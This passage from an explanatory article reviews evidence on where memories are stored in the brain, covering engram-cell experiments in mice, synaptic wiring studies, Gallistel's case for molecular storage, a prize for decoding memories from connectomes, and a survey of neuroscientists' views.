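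These results show that a particular group of cells can trigger a particular memory. They don't show what any of the cells represents, or which of their properties holds the memory. Liu and colleagues think the tagged cells represent the box, and that the link between the box and the shock forms in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. The researchers knew which memory to expect because they had created it. Someone given only a list of the tagged cells could not have said whether the mouse feared a box, liked it or had merely visited it.

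The experiment also does not show that the mouse needs these cells. Liu and colleagues point out that other routes through the hippocampus might produce the same recall. *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed* reports engrams for one memory in several brain regions, and explains that the light has to flash at a suitable rate to trigger recall. Twenty flashes per second worked in the dentate gyrus, but four per second worked better in two other areas. Cells may therefore be part of a memory even if shining light on them fails to trigger it.

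### Recalling a memory whose synapses had not strengthened

In 2015, the same laboratory used tagged cells to test whether a memory depends on stronger synapses. A lasting increase in synaptic strength requires new proteins, so the researchers gave mice anisomycin, which blocks protein production, immediately after fear training. The next day, these mice froze much less than untreated mice when put back in the box.

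The drug had also prevented the usual changes in the tagged cells. *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams*, a review, describes those changes as stronger and more numerous synapses. In the drugged mice, the tagged cells were no different from their untagged neighbours in either respect. Yet when the researchers shone light on these cells in another box, the drugged mice froze as much as the untreated ones. A day later, back in the original box, the drugged mice still seemed not to remember it.

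One difference between tagged and untagged cells remained after the drug. Tagged cells in the dentate gyrus were more likely to connect to tagged cells in CA3, the next stage of the hippocampus, than to untagged ones there. The researchers proposed that the pattern of connections stores the memory and that stronger synapses help an ordinary cue retrieve it.

Suppose, for example, that a cell in the amygdala fires when its input reaches 10 and receives synapses from 12 tagged cells. Returning to the box activates six of them. If learning has raised the strength of each synapse from 1 to 2, the input is 12 and the cell fires. If the drug has kept each strength at 1, the input is only 6 and the mouse doesn't freeze. But light activates all 12 tagged cells at once, so the input is 12 and the cell fires even with weak synapses. A neighbouring cell with synapses from only four tagged cells stays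 silent in every case, so the information about which cell should fire is in the pattern of connections.

The 2016 review *What is memory?* suggests that new connections could last even though the drug blocks the proteins that strengthen them, because learning could turn on silent synapses, which exist physically but normally pass on no signal. These synapses could then persist at ordinary strength. This would make a memory harder to read from a connectome, because a silent synapse and a working one might both appear in the map as connections.

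More recent experiments suggest that the 2015 result depended on how thoroughly the drug blocked protein production. In *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall*, Kim, Hong and Kaang (2026) gave some mice anisomycin alone and others anisomycin plus a second inhibitor, cycloheximide. They then shone light on the endings of axons that run from tagged hippocampal cells to the amygdala.

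| Treatment after training | Mice | Recall in the original box | Recall with light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt water | 9 | Normal | Yes |
| Anisomycin | 8 | Impaired | Yes |
| Anisomycin and cycloheximide | 7 | More severely impaired | No |

Kim and colleagues offer an explanation based on their laboratory's earlier work. A single dose of anisomycin stopped synapses between engram cells from growing larger but mostly let new ones form, whereas blocking protein production for six hours prevented both. If the mixture also prevented both, the first group of drugged mice kept the new connections and the second group never made them. This fits the idea that the pattern of connections matters. But the groups were small, and Kim and colleagues did not examine the synapses in the mice that received the mixture, so the second drug might have prevented recall in some other way.

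Some researchers also doubt that the drug erases anything a mouse needs for ordinary recall. *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* cites experiments in which a second dose of the inhibitor, given just before the test, brought the memory back. The mice had no opportunity to build stronger synapses between training and the test. The drug's effects on the body may have become part of what the mice remembered, so that feeling them again served as a cue.

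Others still consider synaptic strength essential. Cardozo, de Sousa and colleagues (2025) conclude that strengthening the synapses of engram cells is necessary and sufficient for this kind of fear memory. *Encoding of contextual fear memory in hippocampal–amygdala circuit* reports that fear training strengthened the synapses that fear cells in the amygdala receive from hippocampal cells representing the dangerous place, but not those they receive from randomly chosen hippocampal cells. Changes in strength can therefore be specific to a memory, which would be true whether they stored its content or only gave a cue access to content stored elsewhere.

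### Engram cells under an electron microscope

If Hebb's rule applies to these cells, the ones that were active together during learning should be unusually well connected, and a researcher might find an engram in a connectome by looking for such a group. Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025) by tagging cells with an enzyme that produces a dark stain visible in electron microscope images.

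They again used Fos to tag cells that were active during fear training, and examined the brains a week later. They focused on the connections from CA3 to CA1, the next stage of the hippocampus. In both areas, about 9 percent of the main excitatory cells carried the tag. Each block of tissue contained about 200,000 synapses. The main results came from three mice that had received shocks.

About 85 percent of the contacts made by tagged CA3 axons were with untagged CA1 cells. Most CA1 cells were untagged, so even random connections would produce a high percentage. Untagged axons divided their contacts between tagged and untagged cells in about the same proportions, so the cells that were active together showed no strong preference for connecting with one another.

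The tagged axons had also changed at their boutons, the swellings from which an axon releases its transmitter. A typical bouton contacts a single dendritic spine, a small knob on the receiving cell, but some contact several spines, usually on different branches. These multisynaptic boutons were about 1.6 times as common on tagged axons as on untagged ones. On tagged axons, 26 percent of them contacted more than two spines, compared with 11 percent on untagged axons. The total number of boutons per length of axon was nearly the same, so the tagged cells had gained partners, mostly untagged, by adding contacts at each bouton.

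The synapses from tagged axons were also larger. The boutons had nearly twice the usual volume, and the spines they contacted had about 1.3 times the usual volume, whether or not the receiving cell was tagged. In two mice that had explored the same kind of box without shocks, tagged axons had neither extra contacts nor larger synapses, so the changes seem to reflect fear learning and not just recent activity.

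This conflicts with earlier work that used light microscopes. *A Synaptic Framework for the Persistence of Memory Engrams* describes an experiment that labelled synapses in different colours according to whether the cells on each side had been active. After fear training, synapses between active CA3 and CA1 cells were larger and denser. Uytiepo and colleagues suggest that active cells may at first be more likely to connect with one another, and that the pattern they found develops later. They can't test this because their images show only one moment. Fos also misses cells whose activity was too weak to switch it on, so some of the supposedly inactive partners may have taken part in the learning.

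If the new result holds up, researchers may be able to recognise signs of learning in a brain map, such as axons with unusually many multisynaptic boutons. But those signs might reveal only that a cell had taken part in some frightening experience, not which one. The wiring also wouldn't show every change. Uytiepo and colleagues discovered by recording from living brain slices that the tagged CA1 cells had become harder to excite.

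The pattern also makes it hard to identify a memory with a fixed group of cells. Uytiepo and colleagues cite work in which only 16 percent of the CA1 cells active during fear learning became active again during recall. If a memory can activate a largely different group each time, tagging one group would only partly show where the memory is.

### Dense and sparse wiring in CA3

A study of CA3 links wiring to memory on a larger scale. Many CA3 neurons connect to one another, and the area helps to retrieve a whole memory from part of it, as a Hopfield network does. Earlier research had found that neurons have few connections with one another at the proximal end of CA3 and many at the distal end.

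Kong, Zabeh and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Connectivity Shapes Spatial Coding in Hippocampal CA3 Subregions*, filmed activity in the proximal and distal parts of CA3 while mice explored virtual hallways and found places where they received water. Proximal neurons' responses were stable and carried over from one setting to another. Distal neurons' responses changed more over time and were more specific to a setting. In *Mental Maps Linked to Density of Brain Connections in Mice* (2026), the Zuckerman Institute at Columbia University links the sparse wiring to familiar places and the dense wiring to places the mice were still learning.

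The researchers also built artificial networks with sparse or dense connections. The sparse networks were better at recognising familiar environments, and the dense ones were better at recognising new ones. The researchers could control the density of these networks, whereas the two ends of CA3 may differ in many ways besides density, such as the inputs they receive. They then used the networks' predictions to decide which signals to shut down in the hippocampus of living mice, and the results supported a causal role for the circuit's wiring.

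Kong and colleagues therefore found a case where a coarse feature of the wiring helps predict what sort of memory an area supports. But density doesn't reveal which hallways a mouse has visited, because two mice that had learned different hallways could have the same sparse wiring at one end of CA3 and dense wiring at the other.

### The case for memories stored in molecules

The psychologist Charles Gallistel thinks that neuroscientists are looking for memories in the wrong place. Gallistel (2021), in *The physical basis of memory*, argues that the engram is probably in molecules inside neurons, such as RNA, the chemical relative of DNA that cells use to carry genetic information. His argument has six main premises:

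1. Memory stores facts, including quantities such as distances, directions and durations.
2. A synapse of a certain strength records only that two things are associated, and an association is not a fact.
3. To store facts, a brain needs a code, meaning a rule that relates each fact to a physical state.
4. An efficient code builds a huge number of messages from a few simple elements.
5. The brain must be able to produce the coded symbols quickly, in large numbers and with little energy.
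6. RNA and DNA meet these requirements, while synapses and groups of neurons do not.

Gallistel illustrates the second premise with two people, JA and BP, who are associated in someone's mind. The association alone doesn't show whether JA is BP's parent, a town near BP or a chemical that dissolves BP. "JA is the former wife of BP" is a fact, because other conclusions follow from it.

Gallistel thinks it would be wasteful for a brain to use a separate neuron or group of neurons to represent each thing. Samuel Morse could similarly have used one click for A, two for B and so on up to 26 for Z, but messages would have taken far longer to send. Gallistel adds that the firing of neurons expresses a memory but isn't the memory itself, much as the light from a phone's screen isn't the phone's memory.

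Gallistel's main example for the fifth premise is the desert ant, which can wander for more than a kilometre in search of food and then run almost straight home. It does this by keeping a running total of the distance and direction of its steps. He calculates that a kilometre of 1-millimetre steps requires a million updates in about an hour, each to two numbers. A number with a million possible values takes about 20 bits. RNA has four kinds of building block, so each block can hold 2 bits, and a string of 11 blocks would be enough to store the number. Adding a block uses about one molecule of ATP, the cell's energy supply, whereas sending a single spike along a certain kind of axon and releasing transmitter uses about 100 million.

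If the ant wrote two new strings of 11 blocks at every step, the whole trip would take about 22 million molecules of ATP, still less than one spike. This estimate leaves out the energy needed to read the strings, and neurons would probably need spikes to pass the result on. Speed is a bigger problem, because cells build such strings at only 10 to 100 blocks per second, according to Gallistel. At the faster rate, 11 blocks take 0.11 seconds, and the ant takes about 30 steps in that time. The brain would have to build many strings at once or add up several steps before writing each string.

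The running total may also not need long-term storage. It has to last only until the ant gets home, so neurons might hold it as continuing activity, as the fly's compass holds a heading. Gallistel would object that a value held this way becomes less accurate over time, and the fly's compass does drift in darkness. The location of a good food source supports his argument better, because the ant has to remember it after the trip.

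### The Lund experiments and the synaptic reply

Supporters of molecular storage also cite experiments on single neurons at Lund University in Sweden. The researchers recorded from ferrets' Purkinje cells, which are large neurons in the cerebellum. They stimulated the fibres that carry input to a cell and, after a fixed delay of a few tenths of a second or less, stimulated a second fibre that acts as a teaching signal. After many repetitions, the cell learned to pause its firing at about the time the teaching signal was due.

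In the Lund experiments, something in the cell itself seemed to have stored a length of time, which is the sort of quantity Gallistel has in mind. The usual explanation for such timing is that different inputs arrive at different moments, and the cell strengthens or weakens the ones that arrive at the right moment. But the stimulation of the input fibres contained no pattern that marked the delay, and the cell still learned the timing when drugs blocked nearby inhibitory neurons.

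That result is compatible with synaptic storage. Synapses contain many molecules, and a slow chemical reaction at the cell's synapses could measure the delay. In that case the memory would be both molecular and synaptic. The experiments show that a cell can learn an interval without a timed input, but not that it stores the interval as a string of RNA, or that other neurons store places and faces the same way.

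Artificial networks are evidence against the second premise. A language model's weights are only connection strengths, but the model can use them to answer that Angela Merkel's mother tongue is German. The prompt includes the relation "mother tongue" as well as the name, so the model can give different answers to different questions about the same person. Connection strengths can therefore hold facts in Gallistel's sense. This removes one reason to think that brains couldn't store facts in synapses, though it doesn't show that they do.

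These networks also weaken the third premise. Gallistel complains that nobody has a code book for looking up how synapses physically store a given fact. Researchers have no code book for a language model's weights either, yet the model retrieves facts that share the same weights. A network needs only a way to get from a question to an answer. The lack of a code book is a problem for an outside observer who wants to read the memory directly.

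There is also evidence that changing synapses changes memories. *What is memory?* describes an experiment in which researchers impaired a fear memory by weakening the connections of cells in the amygdala, then restored it by strengthening them. Gallistel could reply that synapses only transmit what the molecules store, so weakening them blocks the memory's expression. The light experiments also don't show whether synapses or molecules store the memory, because a tagged cell contains both.

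The molecular theory mostly lacks a mechanism. Gallistel cites a theoretical proposal for how RNA could carry out computations, but no experiment in which a neuron writes a learned quantity into a molecule and later reads it back. The synaptic theory has known mechanisms for both steps. Neurons write by strengthening and weakening synapses, and they read when spikes pass through those synapses. The synaptic theory is therefore better supported at present, even though nobody can yet read a specific fact from a brain's synapses. If Gallistel is right, a perfect connectome would show which neurons communicate but none of the facts they have stored.

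### What would count as reading a memory

The most direct test of whether a brain map contains memories would be to read a memory from it. Aspirational Neuroscience, a group of neuroscientists, has offered a $100,000 prize for decoding a "non-trivial" memory from a static map of synaptic connections. The prize was still on offer when a Brain Inspired panel discussed it in 2025.

The word "non-trivial" excludes things that are too easy to infer. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues give a password and the route through a maze as examples of non-trivial memories. Such memories are specific to one individual, and an observer couldn't guess them from the species or its usual behaviour. Suppose a mouse has learned a maze with ten turns, each left or right. A researcher who identifies the correct route out of 1,024 possibilities has recovered 10 bits, and is very unlikely to have done so by luck.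 By contrast, using synapse size to tell whether a mouse has received shocks recovers at most 1 bit, and doesn't reveal where the shocks occurred.

A fair test also needs someone who knows what the animal learned and can check the answer, but the person reading the map must not know it beforehand. Finding the memory after being told what it is would be much weaker evidence, because a large map contains so many patterns that some would probably fit.

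Birdsong is a favoured test because it meets these requirements well. A zebra finch's learned song barely changes from one performance to the next, but it differs from the songs of other finches. Researchers can record the song before they preserve the brain, then check what they infer from the brain map against the recording. They also know where to look, because the brain area HVC appears to generate the song's timing.

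One hypothesis is that HVC neurons form a chain in which each group sets off the next. If so, the wiring might reveal the order in which they fire. For example, if a map showed strong connections from group C to A, from A to D and from D to B, the groups should fire in the order C, A, D, B. To work out the sounds, a researcher would also have to follow each group's connections to the neurons that control the bird's voice and breathing, and estimate how strongly each connection acts. With maps and recordings from five birds, the researcher could try to match each map to the right song. Random guessing would have a 1 in 120 chance of matching all five correctly.

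Success would show that a learned sequence can be read from wiring. It would be less informative about memories of places or events, which may not have such a simple order. Failure would be hard to interpret, since tracing errors could break the chain in the map, or the order might depend on neuron properties that the map leaves out.

Members of the 2025 panel doubted that even a complete connectome of a mouse would be enough to read one of its memories. The engram experiments support this doubt. Engrams for one fear memory are spread over several regions, and an ordinary connectome has no tag to mark the cells involved. The same synapses also serve many other memories. A researcher who found a promising pattern would still have to work out what its cells represent, perhaps by tracing them back to the senses through many intermediate areas, a much longer path than the one from HVC to the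 voice in the songbird.

### What neuroscientists expect

*What is memory?* claimed a "clear consensus" that engrams are in specific groups of synapses. To find out whether neuroscientists agreed, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 of them in 2024. Thirty-three had published on engrams or related subjects, and 279 had presented work at a conference on computational and systems neuroscience.

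Of those who answered, 70.5 percent agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. Fewer, 45.6 percent, agreed that it would be possible in principle to extract at least one non-trivial memory from a static snapshot of an entire brain, while 32.1 percent disagreed.

The snapshot in that question was far more detailed than any existing connectome, because it included the state of individual biomolecules. Someone who agreed with Gallistel that memories are in RNA could have answered yes, so the 45.6 percent does not measure how many neuroscientists think a wiring map would be enough. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5 percent chose recordings of changing activity and 43 percent chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

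Another question concerned a brain preserved with aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the tissue chemically and then stores it at very low temperature. Respondents had to assume that the procedure had worked perfectly. Their median estimate was 41 percent for the chance that such a brain would retain enough information to decode some long-term memories. But the answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent, so the median doesn't reflect a consensus. The median was 30 percent among the engram researchers and 50 percent among the others, but there were so few engram researchers that the difference could be due to chance.

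The survey also asked about whole brain emulation, a computer copy that would behave like the original brain. Respondents gave a median 40 percent chance that an emulation based on a preserved brain and general data on the species' neurons would reproduce the animal's long-term memories. The median rose to 62 percent if researchers also had recordings from the same animal's brain cells. Many respondents evidently expected the recordings to provide information that the brain's structure would not.

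These figures may not represent neuroscientists in general. Only 12.1 percent of the engram researchers and 7.3 percent of the conference group responded, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to finish the survey. The invitation described it only as being about the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited this bias. Some respondents who agreed that memories are mainly in synapses wrote that they were uncertain about their answers, and one used the phrase "wild speculation".

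The survey's organisers also have ties to brain preservation. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which supports research on preserving people after death, and Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote a book called *The Future Loves You: How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. These ties may have influenced which questions they asked, though they don't make the answers wrong. The assumption of perfect preservation, for instance, leaves out the damage a brain suffers when blood stops flowing, as Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues acknowledge.

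The 70.5 and 45.6 percent figures are compatible because they come from different questions. A snapshot that included every molecule would presumably include the connections and synaptic strengths, but a person can believe that a memory is in the synapses and still doubt that anyone could work out what it is from the synapses alone.
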